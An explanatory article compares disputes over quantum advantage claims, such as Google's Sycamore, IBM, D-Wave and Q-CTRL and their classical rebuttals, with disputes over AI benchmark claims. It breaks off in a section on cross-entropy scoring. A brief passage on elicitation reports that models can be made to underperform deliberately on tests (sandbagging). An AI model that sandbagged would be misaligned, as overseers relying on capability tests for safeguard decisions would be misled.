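# Moving goalposts in capability claims: quantum advantage and AI benchmarks compared

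## What a capability claim says and how it can fail

A capability claim is a statement that a system can do a given task, at a given standard, under given conditions, often better than a named rival. Companies and universities make such claims about quantum computers, which calculate with the quantum states of small physical systems, and about artificial intelligence (AI) models, programs that learn from data to produce text, code and other output. Other researchers then test the claims. They may find that an ordinary computer program does as well as the quantum machine, or that the AI model's training data included the test questions. Disputes over such findings easily become disputes about moving the goalposts, which means changing what counts as success after the result is in. To judge these disputes, a reader needs to know what the system did and exactly what its makers claimed.

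### Qubits, circuits and classical simulation

An ordinary computer, which physicists call a classical computer, stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits. A qubit can be in a superposition of 0 and 1 until someone measures it (Starr, 2026, *Quantum Computers Just Passed a Test That Classical Computers Fundamentally Can't*). The measurement leaves a single definite outcome. Describing one qubit takes two numbers, called amplitudes, one for each possible outcome. The squared size of an amplitude is the probability of that outcome. Two qubits have four possible outcomes (00, 01, 10 and 11), so describing them takes four amplitudes. Each additional qubit doubles the number of amplitudes, so describing n qubits takes 2^n of them, which is 1,024 for ten qubits and about 1.2 × 10^21 for 70.

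Describing each qubit separately would take only 2n numbers, but this fails unless the qubits are independent. Qubits that have interacted are usually entangled, and separate descriptions then miss most of the information in their joint state. Preskill (2012), in *Quantum computing and the entanglement frontier*, compared such a state to a 100-page book. Reading ten pages of an ordinary book reveals about a tenth of its content, but reading ten pages of the quantum book reveals almost nothing, because nearly all the information lies in the correlations among the pages.

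A quantum circuit is a sequence of gates, simple operations on one or two qubits at a time, and it normally ends with a measurement of every qubit. Measuring n qubits yields a string of n bits, and the next run of the same circuit will usually yield a different string. The circuit determines the probability of each string, so many experiments use a sampling task, in which the goal is to produce strings with the probabilities determined by a given circuit. In random circuit sampling, the best-known version, the experimenters choose the gates at random, which leaves a classical program little structure to exploit. Real devices make errors at every step. Physicists measure the effect of these errors by fidelity, which is the overlap between the state the device prepared and the state it should have prepared, on a scale from 0 to 1.

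Classical simulation means reproducing a quantum computer's output, exactly or closely enough, on an ordinary computer. The most direct method keeps all 2^n amplitudes of an n-qubit state in memory and updates them gate by gate. For 70 qubits, at eight bytes per amplitude, they would fill more than nine billion terabytes. Other methods can require far fewer resources. Preskill noted in 2012 that if the qubits sit on a line and few gates cross any given cut, the state is only slightly entangled and has a short classical description. Tensor networks use this kind of structure to store and compute a quantum state as many small linked arrays.

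### How an AI model gets its score

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, a program feeds it text, has it predict the next word or piece of a word, and adjusts the numbers to make the correct one more probable. Developers then train it further, for example on human ratings of its answers and on problems whose solutions a program can check. Nobody specifies in advance what the finished model will be able to do, so its developers have to find out by testing it.

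Much of that testing uses benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviews about 110 critical studies of benchmarking. It defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that a research community takes to represent some task or ability and uses as a shared framework for comparing models. Each item in the dataset pairs an input, such as a mathematics question, with the desired output. The metric, often the percentage of right answers, summarizes a model's performance as one number. The test items should be separate from the training data, since a model that has already seen the answers may simply repeat them.

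The word "represent" is important in that definition. Few people need to know whether a model can answer these particular questions. They care about the score because they expect it to hold for questions the test leaves out.

### The five parts of a claim

On 30 July, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced that IBM's quantum computer had finished in about 15 minutes a computation that would need "infeasible amounts of time with leading classical computing methods". *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The experimenters start with a circuit of Clifford gates, which classical computers can simulate efficiently, and insert T gates, which make simulation inefficient. Additional qubits check for errors, and the experimenters keep only the runs in which no check detects an error. The score is a lower bound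 on the fidelity. For the circuit in the announcement, the bound was 0.284 at 95% confidence, according to *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (Manabe, Gu and Pan, 2026).

An AI example is the high score OpenAI announced in December 2024 on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the benchmark.

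| Part of the claim | IBM and Chicago | OpenAI on ARC-AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Sample from one circuit with 70 qubits, 2,415 two-qubit gates and 468 T gates | Infer the rule of each grid puzzle and apply it |
| Scoring rule | Lower bound on fidelity | Share of test puzzles solved |
| Rival | "Leading classical computing methods" | Earlier models and human solvers |
| Conditions | About 15 minutes; runs with a detected error thrown away | Computing costs estimated at hundreds of thousands of dollars |
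| Date | 30 July 2026 | December 2024 |

Headlines tend to keep the task and omit the rest of the claim. For ARC-AGI, the most important omission is the conditions, since a buyer who spends a few cents per question has no reason to expect the same score. For IBM, it is the rival the machine was compared with. The press release compares the machine with "leading" classical methods in one place, but in another Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research, calls the computation "beyond the practical reach of classical computers". Gambetta's claim is much easier to overturn because it covers all classical methods, not just the ones the team had considered.

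### Quantum supremacy and Hangleiter's three criteria

The wider comparison dates from 2012, when Preskill, a theoretical physicist at the California Institute of Technology, introduced the term "quantum supremacy" for the stage at which controllable quantum machines can do things that "ordinary digital computers" cannot. The task did not have to be useful, as Preskill (2019) made explicit in *Why I Called It ‘Quantum Supremacy’*. He had considered "quantum advantage" but found it too weak, because a horse that wins by a nose also has an advantage. "Advantage" is now the usual word, and "supremacy" has drawn objections for its association with white supremacy. In *Quantum Computational Supremacy*, Harrow and Montanaro (2018) defined the term more strictly, requiring a task "beyond the capability of any classical computer".

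A more practical version comes from the physicist Dominik Hangleiter. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, asks for three things:

1. The device solves a computational task set in advance. It receives an input, and someone programs it to solve the task for that input. Without this condition any complicated physical object would count as a computer that is very good at predicting itself.
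2. The gap between quantum and classical running times grows disproportionately, ideally exponentially, as the problem gets larger. A fixed lead, even a big one, could disappear with the next supercomputer.
3. No classical machine can solve the actual task "at the time".

The last three words tie the claim to a date, which Harrow and Montanaro's wording does not. An experiment can therefore meet Hangleiter's criteria in one year and still turn out, a few years later, to have been within reach of a classical computer. *A framework for quantum advantage* (Lanes, Beji and colleagues, 2025), written at IBM and the French quantum computer maker Pasqal, also requires that the experimenters be able to validate that the output is correct.

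### What it takes to refute a claim

"No classical computer can do this" is a claim about every program that anyone could write, including programs nobody has thought of yet. It means that every classical algorithm fails at the task within the stated time and hardware. One successful algorithm refutes the claim, while failed attempts make it more believable but never prove it. Hangleiter accepts this for the whole theory of computational difficulty, where he says the only real evidence that a task is hard is that nobody has an efficient algorithm for it, or for some well-studied task to which it reduces. Lanes and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, nobody knows whether a substantial unconditional gap between quantum and classical computing exists. They want researchers to treat each advantage claim as a falsifiable hypothesis.

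Some of these hypotheses have failed. In *The vast world of quantum advantage*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) call a quantum method a "pseudo-advantage" if it appears to beat every classical approach until someone finds an overlooked classical strategy that matches it. Their example is recommendation systems, where a quantum algorithm seemed to offer an exponential speedup and researchers later found classical algorithms with comparable performance.

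IBM's claim met its first counterexample within weeks. Manabe and colleagues noticed that the circuit, a line of 70 qubits with open ends, can be calculated by sweeping along the line instead of forward in time. The largest array this needs has 2^35 entries, or 256 gibibytes, while the direct method needs 2^70 entries. On 256 graphics processors (GPUs), they computed the exact probabilities of all 2,051 strings that IBM had published in 37.3 minutes. Martiel and colleagues then replaced the circuit with one of 64 qubits on a ring, which blocks this method, and Manabe and colleagues judged that their exact methods could not practically simulate it. The new circuit went unmatched until November, when Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, drew 1,389 samples, the same number as the quantum device, in 864 seconds on eight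 GPUs. The device had taken 870 seconds. The classical samples also had a much higher guaranteed fidelity, at least 0.908 compared with 0.349 for the device.

When IBM made its July claim, the GPUs were already on the market and only the algorithm was missing. So "no known method can do this" may well have been true on 30 July, but "no classical computer can do this" was false from the start, though nobody knew it. Google's 2019 estimate of 10,000 years had the same weakness because it described one algorithm, as Qiu and colleagues point out, and set no lower limit for others. None of this refutes claims about other circuits, though people often think it does. When Hangleiter asked two audiences, mostly physicists, whether anyone had achieved quantum advantage, fewer than half said yes. His impression was that they had dismissed the whole line of work after the simulation of its first experiment.

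The universal statement can sometimes be proved. Starr reports on a game that Quantinuum researchers ran on the company's quantum computers with up to 55 qubits. All possible strings are secretly divided into two equal groups, and the player receives a random member of the first group and has to return a member of the second. A classical player can do little more than avoid the string it received. With eight possible strings, four of the remaining seven are right, a 57% chance, and the chance falls towards one half as the strings get longer. The quantum player receives a superposition of the entire first group, converts it into a superposition of the second, and only then measures. With perfect hardware it always wins, and the real machine beat the classical limit in every experiment. The limit is a theorem, so no classical program can beat it. But the proof depends on giving the quantum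 player an input that a classical computer can use only by measuring it, so it does not carry over to tasks where both players start from the same written description.

Claims of ability have a different logical form, because they need only one sound demonstration. For "This model can prove this theorem", that is a valid proof. A demonstration is sound if the answer is right and the model produced it under the stated conditions without copying it from its training data. Later failures do not undo a sound success, but frequency still matters. A model that succeeds once in fifty attempts can do the task in one sense, but it would be a mistake to rely on it.

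"This model is good at mathematics" goes further, because it is an inference from a sample. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 benchmark questions correctly. If the 100 are a random draw from a larger pool, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on the whole pool is roughly 72% to 88%. That interval doesn't apply to questions outside the pool, which are usually the ones of interest. Researchers use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures the ability it is named after, and Eriksson and colleagues list problems with it among the systemic flaws of current benchmarks. Evidence that the sample was unrepresentative damages a claim of this kind, but a single counterexample does little, because the claim allows for some failures.

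"This model cannot do this" is again a universal claim, meaning that the model fails however it is used within the stated limits. It could be used with different prompts, tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, larger computing budgets or further training. Researchers use the term elicitation for the effort to bring out what a model can do by these means. One good prompt refutes a claim of inability, just as one good algorithm refutes a claim of quantum advantage. Eriksson and colleagues also mention work showing that developers can program models to underperform deliberately on tests, a problem known as sandbagging.

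Failed attempts to disprove a claim are stronger evidence for it when many capable people have tried. IBM opened its claim to such attempts by posting its circuits and samples on the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public site that compares quantum results with classical ones. IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* says that announcing an advantage "does not close the case". For an unreleased AI model, often only the developer and a few invited testers can search for a prompt that elicits a capability. This weakens claims that the model lacks that capability, which developers rely on when making decisions about safeguards.

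### Three attacks and two directions

Critics of a capability claim usually do one of three things. One is to produce a stronger rival, as Manabe and colleagues did. This refutes the claim of superiority but does not change the machine's own performance. It even helped IBM, because the exact probabilities gave an independent estimate of the device's fidelity, about 0.35, which was compatible with the bound IBM had reported.

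A capability claim can also fail because the answers had leaked. In AI this is called contamination, and it means that the training data contained test questions or answers. Something roughly similar can happen in quantum schemes where the examiner hides a secret in the circuit and uses it to check the samples. Qiu and colleagues recall that the first such scheme failed when someone extracted the secret by classical means.

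A claim can also fail if someone finds an easier route to a high score, one that doesn't need the ability the test should measure. A model may pick the right option in a multiple-choice test from the way the options are worded. In random circuit sampling, a classical program can reach a high cross-entropy score, the usual measure, without sampling from the right distribution. Leaks and easier routes damage a claim more than a stronger rival does, because they call into question whether the machine did the task at all.

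Defenders of a claim, and sometimes its critics, may then move the goalposts, either raising the standard or lowering it. They raise it when they add a condition that the original standard lacked. Lanes and colleagues did this in 2025 when they argued that several earlier claims based on random circuit sampling "remain unsubstantiated" because nobody had certified the accuracy of the computation. Preskill's definition had not required a certificate. The demand may be a good one, but two of the people who made it, Gambetta and Ali Javadi-Abhari, later co-wrote the paper behind IBM's claim, whose main selling point is such a certificate.

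People sometimes treat a weaker result as if it were the one originally claimed. A company does this if it announces that classical computers cannot do a task and, after someone does it on one, says it meant only the methods known at the time. Challengers can do it too. IBM's task was to produce new strings, while Manabe and colleagues computed the probabilities of existing strings. They say that this alone does not simulate the sampling task, and they give a separate figure for the sampling workload of 10.6 minutes on the same machines, which is projected rather than measured. Anyone who cites the 37.3 minutes as the time it took to repeat IBM's experiment is making a substitution that Manabe and colleagues did not make.

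## Quantum experiments against the best classical simulation

A claim of quantum advantage depends on the classical method used for comparison, which the claimants usually choose themselves. LaRose (2024), in *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage*, compares the best classical algorithm on the best classical computer with the best quantum algorithm on the best quantum computer. Nobody has a list of all classical algorithms, so in practice a reader looks for ways the claimants could have made the classical method stronger. They may have used only a general-purpose package instead of trying methods that fit the layout and symmetries of their circuit. They may have used few graphics processors or none. They may also have required the classical computer to produce a harder output, or a more accurate one, than the quantum machine did.

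LaRose also grades responses to such claims. A large reduction in classical simulation time counts as a challenge, and evidence that a near-future classical computer could perform the task counts as a weak refutation. A full refutation requires a classical simulation that finishes faster than the quantum machine.

### Google's 10,000 years

On 23 October 2019 Google announced that its Sycamore processor had sampled from a random circuit with 53 qubits and 20 cycles. Each cycle is a round of single-qubit gates followed by a round of two-qubit gates. The chip produced a million strings in 200 seconds. Its fidelity was about 0.002, so the output resembled a mixture in which one string in 500 came from the circuit's ideal distribution and the rest were random. Google estimated that Summit, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, would need 10,000 years for the same task.

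The first reply came two days before the announcement, because a NASA server had accidentally posted the paper in September. IBM, which had built Summit, proposed the direct method of storing every amplitude. A 53-qubit state has 2^53 amplitudes, or about 9.0 × 10^15, which take up 72 petabytes at 8 bytes each. Summit's working memory was far too small for this, but its disks were large enough, and IBM estimated that the calculation would take two and a half days. It would also have given every amplitude exactly, which is much more than Sycamore produced.

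Nobody ran the proposed simulation. LaRose, writing five years later, calls the challenge unsubstantiated for that reason, and *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021) places it "at a stage of ideas rather than results". The proposal did show that Google had compared its processor with a narrow choice of classical method, since the 10,000-year estimate assumed a simulation that didn't use Summit's disks.

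### How to contract a circuit

The method that eventually matched Sycamore avoids storing the full state by treating the circuit as a tensor network, in which every gate is a small array of numbers. A single-qubit gate is a 2 × 2 array, with one index for the qubit's value before the gate and one for its value after. A two-qubit gate has four indices and 16 entries. Where one gate's output feeds the next gate, the two arrays share an index. To contract them, a program multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products over both values of the shared index, as in matrix multiplication. If the program fixes the circuit's inputs at 0 and its outputs at the bits of a chosen string, contracting the whole network leaves a single number, which is the string's amplitude.

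Every order of contraction gives the same answer, but the time and memory needed differ enormously. An intermediate array with 30 open indices has about a billion entries, and each further index doubles that number. Working from the first gate to the last leads to an array with 53 open indices, which would take up 72 petabytes, the same as IBM's figure. Programs therefore search through many orders for one that keeps the largest array small. *Classical Simulation of Quantum Supremacy Circuits* (2020), from the Chinese company Alibaba, used such a search to cut the estimate for Sycamore's task from 10,000 years to less than 20 days. Alibaba's researchers timed sample pieces of the job but did not run all of it.

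If the largest array still doesn't fit in memory, the program can slice the network. It picks a shared index, sets it to 0 and contracts the rest, then sets it to 1 and contracts again, and adds the two results. Slicing k indices turns one large job into 2^k smaller ones. These need no communication until the final sum, so thousands of GPUs can run them in parallel, but slicing repeats some of the work. In *Leapfrogging Sycamore*, Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that within the 80 gigabytes of a single GPU, the Sycamore network breaks into 2^30 jobs of 3.95 seconds each. When eight GPUs pool their memory, it breaks into only 2^24 jobs of 2.95 seconds, which makes the same hardware 10.7 times as fast.

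The last reduction in computing time comes from Sycamore's errors, because a simulation only has to match the chip's fidelity of 0.002. Each sliced job sums a separate group of paths through the circuit, and the groups contribute about equally to the final state. Summing a fraction f of them therefore gives a state with fidelity of about f, so the program can run just one job in 500. It could instead compute 2,000 perfect strings and mix in 998,000 random ones. Google's estimate of 10,000 years already allowed for low fidelity, so the fall to 20 days came from better contraction.

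### The simulations that people ran

In March 2021, *Simulating the Sycamore quantum supremacy circuits* reported generating a million strings on 60 GPUs, with a cross-entropy score of 0.739, hundreds of times Sycamore's. But the strings were correlated, because the program fixed most of the bits in advance and varied only the others. This took relatively little computation, since one contraction covered all the variations. Sycamore's strings are independent, and producing a million independent strings this way would have required repeating the contraction many times. A run on the Chinese Sunway supercomputer later that year took 304 seconds but also produced correlated strings.

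In *Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits*, Pan, Chen and Zhang (2021) chose about a million groups of 64 strings at random, computed the amplitudes of all of them in one sliced tensor-network contraction, and then drew one string from each group. To reduce the computation, they cut eight connections in the network, which removed four two-qubit gates. Each cut halves the fidelity, so eight cuts leave 1/256, and smaller approximations lowered it to 0.0037, still nearly twice Sycamore's. The calculation consisted of 65,536 jobs of about 427 seconds each, and 512 GPUs finished it in 15 hours.

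Summit had more than 27,000 GPUs of the same model and could have finished the work in about 17 minutes if it had spread perfectly across them. The error in the 2019 estimate therefore came from the algorithm rather than the hardware.

Fifteen hours is still far longer than 200 seconds, and classical simulation did not overtake Sycamore in speed until 2024. Zhao and colleagues then produced three million independent strings in 86.4 seconds, compared with Sycamore's 600. They called this the first unambiguous refutation of Sycamore's advantage, but they matched only its score, which they raised by keeping the most likely string from each group. The fidelity of the underlying simulation was 0.00018, less than a tenth of Sycamore's. A month later, in *Achieving Energetic Superiority Through System-Level Quantum Circuit Simulation*, Fu, Su and colleagues (2024) reached a fidelity of 0.002 in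 14.22 seconds without that selection, using 2.39 kilowatt-hours of electricity compared with Sycamore's 4.3.

| Run | Hardware | Time | Independent strings? | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, 2019 | Sycamore, 53 qubits | 200 s per million strings | Yes | Fidelity 0.002 |
| *Simulating the Sycamore quantum supremacy circuits*, March 2021 | 60 GPUs | 5 days | No | Score 0.739 |
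| Sunway, 2021 | Supercomputer | 304 s | No | Not comparable |
| Pan and colleagues, November 2021 | 512 GPUs | 15 hours | Yes | Fidelity 0.0037 |
| Zhao and colleagues, June 2024 | 1,432 GPUs | 86.4 s | Yes | Score 0.002, fidelity 0.00018 |
| Fu and colleagues, July 2024 | Up to 2,304 GPUs | 14.22 s | Yes | Fidelity 0.002 |

Google had accepted the outcome before then. *Phase Transitions in Random Circuit Sampling* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2023) estimates that the supercomputer Frontier could do the 2019 task in about six seconds. The experiment can still count as quantum advantage by Hangleiter's criterion, which depends on what classical machines could do at the time. It was two years before anyone did the task on a classical machine, and nearly five before anyone did it faster than the quantum processor.

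### Photons and the first 127-qubit chip

Gaussian boson sampling uses light in place of qubits. Experimenters send squeezed light, whose photons come in pairs, through a network of beam splitters and record where the photons come out. In December 2020 the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) announced that its machine Jiuzhang did this about 10^14 times as fast as a supercomputer could. Many photons in a real machine never reach a detector, but the comparison did not let the classical simulation take advantage of this loss.

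A 2023 algorithm exploits photon loss to simulate photonic experiments classically. It splits the light into a part that behaves classically, which an ordinary computer can sample easily, and a smaller quantum remainder, which a tensor network handles. The remainder shrinks as the apparatus loses more photons, so the algorithm doesn't undermine advantage claims for machines that lose few. LaRose lists four photonic claims, three from USTC and one from the Canadian company Xanadu, as weakly refuted by this algorithm.

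Classical simulations matched IBM's 2023 experiment much sooner. IBM used a 127-qubit chip to simulate a grid of interacting magnetic spins through 60 layers of two-qubit gates. Noise distorted the measured averages, so IBM corrected them by deliberately adding noise at several levels and extrapolating back to zero noise. The paper claimed "evidence for the utility" of quantum computing rather than advantage, though LaRose and others count it among the advantage claims.

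For comparison, IBM had tried matrix product states, which are tensor networks arranged in a line, and a restricted kind of two-dimensional network. Both failed on the hardest circuits, and neither suited the chip, whose qubits have at most three neighbours each and whose shortest closed loop runs through 12 qubits. Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Advantage*, describe a method that takes advantage of this kind of layout. It gives each qubit a tensor and links the tensors as the chip links the qubits. Calculating how the rest of the network affects any one tensor takes a lot of computation, so the method uses belief propagation, which approximates the effect with small arrays called messages, one for each link. At each tensor, the program combines the messages from neighbouring tensors to compute new ones, and it repeats this until the messages stop changing. The result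 is exact on a network without loops and usually good on one whose loops are long.

Within two weeks of IBM's paper, a group at the Flatiron Institute in New York had used belief propagation to get more accurate values than the chip. A group at the California Institute of Technology did the same with a different method. IBM's noise correction result still held, since the correction had produced sensible values on a chip of that size.

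### D-Wave's spin glasses

D-Wave builds quantum annealers, which put their qubits into a simple starting state and then gradually switch on the couplings between them, instead of running gates. In a spin glass the couplings are random, so the qubits pull one another in conflicting directions. D-Wave posted its claim in March 2024 and published it in *Science* a year later. Scientific American's *Controversial 'Quantum Advantage' Claim Made by Computing Firm D-Wave* put the classical time at hundreds of thousands of years on the largest conventional supercomputers. D-Wave ran its experiments on several kinds of lattice with up to 567 qubits and tested them against several tensor network and neural network methods.

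A reply from the Flatiron Institute appeared in the same month as the *Science* paper. Tindall, Mello and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks*, again matched the network to the lattice. They used belief propagation to simulate the state's evolution, then a more computationally demanding method that corrects for loops to calculate the correlations between pairs of qubits. On systems small enough for near-exact reference values, their errors were lower than the annealer's on two lattices and similar on a third. For a fixed annealing time, the computation required grew only in proportion to the number of qubits.

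King, Nocera and colleagues (2025) replied for D-Wave on 10 April, in a *Comment on* the Flatiron paper. They praised the simulations but listed what was missing:

- the biclique lattice, in which every qubit of one group couples to every qubit of another;
- the largest three-dimensional lattices and the longest annealing times;
- couplings of exactly +1 or −1, which spread correlations fastest;
- complete output strings, and averages over four qubits at a time.

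Most of this is fair, because it was already in D-Wave's original experiments. The Flatiron simulations were strongest in two dimensions, on a lattice that D-Wave says it deliberately left out of its claim. One three-dimensional experiment is different, because D-Wave enlarged it from 432 qubits to 3,367 after the Flatiron paper came out. The larger experiment is a new claim and cannot be used to defend the original one. The Flatiron group has also since added a simulation of a 192-qubit diamond lattice to its paper.

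By May 2026 D-Wave was pointing to the biclique lattice as the part that no one had simulated classically. The computation needed for belief propagation grows exponentially with the number of neighbours each qubit has, and on a biclique each qubit has a great many. Less than four weeks later, Sels (2026) responded with *Truncated Wigner dynamics of biclique quantum spin glasses*, which uses a method without tensor networks. The method replaces each qubit with a classical arrow that starts in a partly random direction, rotates the arrows under one another's pull, and averages over many runs. The approximation improved as the lattices grew. It reproduced the four-qubit averages and gave 5.96 for an exponent whose theoretical value is 6, using very little computation. However, the only exact checks were on systems of up to 16 qubits, where the method was a few per cent off at long annealing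 times.

Wiersema (2026), who co-authored D-Wave's original paper, reported the broadest simulation so far in September, in *Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo*. The method represents the quantum state with a formula whose parameters are updated step by step as the couplings change. On all four lattice types he tried, the errors in the pair correlations were close to the annealer's wherever reference values existed. For a 72-qubit biclique, the simulation agreed with the annealer to within about 7.6%. But the simulations took hundreds of GPU hours, while the annealer took seconds, and the largest instances still require too much computation for this method. In LaRose's terms, this is a challenge. D-Wave keeps its lead in speed and on the hardest three-dimensional cases, but the claim that classical methods can't reproduce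 any of its full set of experiments no longer holds.

### Q-CTRL's factor of 3,000

On 6 May 2026 Q-CTRL (2026), a quantum software company, announced a 3,000-fold speedup and "evidence of practical quantum advantage". The company simulated a standard model in materials physics, in which electrons hop along a chain of 60 sites and interact when two share a site. The simulation used 120 qubits of an IBM processor and took 166 seconds. The measured bit strings gave 7,260 averages at each moment, which described how full each site was and how the occupations of each pair were correlated.

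*Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation of large-scale Fermi-Hubbard models* (Hartnett, Najafi and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical simulation as a matrix product state with a bond dimension of 4,096, which is the number of values in the index that neighbouring arrays share. A larger bond dimension can hold more entanglement, but the computing time grows with its cube. The popular package ITensor, on 32 virtual processor cores, needed more than 160 hours, about 3,500 times 166 seconds. The revised paper adds a second free package, TeNPy, which took 23 hours on the same machine. The lead was therefore really about 500-fold, and the choice of package accounted for most of the 3,000-fold figure.

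The GPU rebuttal came in June from the company Multiverse Computing. In *Pushing the Classical Frontier of 1D Fermi–Hubbard Quench Dynamics*, Rausch, Singh and colleagues (2026) kept Q-CTRL's general classical method but added optimizations that Q-CTRL had left out. They ran the simulation on a GPU, used a larger symmetry of the electron model to shrink the arrays, and skipped a slow step once the arrays had stopped growing. This cut the classical run time to about 100 minutes and the quantum computer's speed advantage to a factor of 36. With bond dimensions of up to 62,000, they also confirmed the quantum results over the entire simulated period, including the last stretch, where Q-CTRL's classical check had failed.

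In their revised paper, Hartnett and colleagues welcome this as a "constructive sharpening". They correctly note that it took new software to narrow the gap, and the press release did name "industry-standard classical software" as the comparison. But beating the standard packages is a much weaker claim than "practical quantum advantage" suggests.

In August, a classical simulation eliminated the rest of the lead. Ouyang, Chi and Chan (2026), in *Fast classical simulation of 'Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation...'*, computed only the 7,260 averages, not the full quantum state. They contracted the network along the chain instead of forward in time, as Manabe and colleagues did with IBM's 70-qubit circuit, so a bond dimension of 32 was enough. One GPU needed 54 minutes for all the pairs. On up to 120 GPUs, the calculation would take an estimated 161 seconds and cost about 30 dollars.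 The time estimate is cautious because it is the measured time of the longest of 120 independent jobs. Q-CTRL had considered computing the averages separately but rejected the idea because it estimated that this would take tens of thousands of processor cores. The Caltech method needs far fewer because most of the work for one average can be reused for the others.

| Claim | Classical reply | Time between them | What survived |
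| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jiuzhang, December 2020: photon sampling 10^14 times as fast as a supercomputer | Tensor network algorithm that uses photon loss | Two and a half years | The case for machines with little loss |
| IBM, June 2023: spin dynamics on 127 qubits | Belief propagation, more accurate than the chip | Under two weeks | The noise correction |
| D-Wave, March 2025: spin glasses out of classical reach | Tindall and colleagues on three lattices; Sels and Wiersema on bicliques | Same month; 15 to 18 months for bicliques | Speed, and the largest and hardest three-dimensional cases |
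| Q-CTRL, May 2026: 3,000-fold speedup | Rausch and colleagues cut it to 36; Ouyang and colleagues removed it | One month; 15 weeks | The accuracy of the quantum results |

### Why noise and structure help the classical side

The connections between qubits on IBM's chip formed few short loops, and the electrons in Q-CTRL's problem sat on a line and had a symmetry. Problems from physics tend to have such structure, which classical methods can use. Random circuits on a two-dimensional grid have very little, which makes them harder to simulate but also nearly useless. Tindall and colleagues, whose work greatly weakened D-Wave's claim, still describe random circuits as strong evidence of quantum advantage.

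Noise lowers the fidelity that a simulation has to match, as with Sycamore. Strong noise can also change the problem itself. According to *Noisy Monitored Quantum Circuits* (2025), it in effect breaks the quantum state into weakly correlated pieces, and a classical program can imitate the output by simulating only some of them. Google Quantum AI and collaborators varied the noise on small circuits and found a sharp transition at a critical number of errors per cycle, counted over the whole chip. For two-dimensional grids, they put that number at no less than 0.47. Below that, correlations eventually span all the qubits.

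Google's 67-qubit experiment reached a fidelity of about 0.001 after 32 cycles, or roughly 0.2 errors per cycle, well below the boundary of 0.47. But errors per cycle rise with the number of qubits. With gates of the same quality, a chip of about 150 qubits would reach the boundary, so adding qubits without improving the gates can eventually make a random circuit easier to simulate classically.

Theorems support the same conclusion. In 2022 Dorit Aharonov and colleagues proved that if every gate has a fixed error rate, a classical computer can sample from a random circuit in polynomial time, which grows only as a power of the number of qubits. The proof writes the output as a sum over paths, each recording which qubits carry information at each step. Noise shrinks a path's contribution for every qubit it touches. With 1% noise, a path that touches qubits 500 times keeps 0.7% of its weight,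 so the algorithm can ignore paths that touch qubits many times and add up the rest. In 2024 Thomas Schuster and colleagues extended the idea to averages measured on any noisy circuit, random or not. The error is small for most starting states, but not all.

These results are asymptotic. They describe how the running time grows, not how long a given chip would take to simulate, so they do not show that anyone can simulate today's machines. In the 2022 algorithm, the exponent in the running time grows in proportion to one over the error rate, so at an error rate of half a percent it is on the order of 200. Aharonov and colleagues say that the algorithm is not practical for existing experiments. The theorem also applies only to circuits whose output is spread widely over the possible strings.

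The assumptions about noise matter as much. The proof requires the error rate to stay fixed as the circuit grows, but LaRose says that in most experiments the rate falls as the system gets larger. The proof also assumes noise that pushes qubits towards complete randomness. Real qubits tend to decay towards 0 as well, and LaRose lists efficient sampling under that kind of noise as an open question. The theorems also don't cover machines that correct their errors as they run.

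### Random circuits that remain unmatched

LaRose's list, which runs to 2024, classifies two random circuit experiments as unrefuted, both from Google in April 2023. One used 67 qubits and 32 cycles, the other 70 qubits and 24 cycles. The list classifies USTC's 2021 experiments, with 56 and 60 qubits, as challenged but not refuted. Google Quantum AI and collaborators estimate that the Frontier supercomputer would need 20 minutes for the 56-qubit task and 40 days for the 60-qubit task. USTC's chip took 4.2 hours for the 60-qubit task. Google has since run larger circuits on its Willow chip, and USTC has done so on Zuchongzhi 3.0. The published estimates of classical simulation time for those circuits are longer.

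Google estimates that simulating the 70-qubit circuit on Frontier would take 50 years, without considering disk storage. Its estimates for the 67-qubit circuit depend on how much memory and storage the simulation can use. The simulation would take 10^13 years if each GPU used only its own memory, 10,000 years if it could use all of Frontier's working memory, and 12 years if it could also use all the disks with no delay for moving data. The 12-year figure is the best one to cite to a sceptic because it assumes the most favourable conditions for the classical computer.

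Sycamore's estimated classical runtime fell by a factof about 20 billion in under five years, and the same reduction would cut a 12-year estimate to well below a second. Another reduction that large is unlikely to come as easily, because the 2023 estimates already include the contraction methods behind most of the first one. Google also could not compute the score of the full 67-qubit circuit, so it estimated the fidelity and checked the estimate on versions of the circuit cut into patches small enough to simulate.

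## Checking a result that cannot be recomputed

Nobody has simulated Google's 67-qubit circuit, so researchers cannot compare the chip's output with the correct probabilities. *Peaked quantum advantage using error correction* (Deshpande, Fefferman and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general problem, because the usual way to verify a quantum advantage experiment requires a full classical simulation and so works only where classical computers can also do the task. Beyond that range, researchers depend on indirect evidence that the device worked as intended, and most of this evidence starts from the cross-entropy score.

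### How the cross-entropy score works

To score a device, an experimenter takes each string it returned, calculates the probability that the ideal circuit would produce that string, and averages these probabilities. The cross-entropy score is 2^n times the average, minus 1, where n is the number of qubits. If p(x) is the ideal probability of string x, and q(x) is the probability that the device returns it, then

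score = 2^n × Σ p(x) q(x) − 1.

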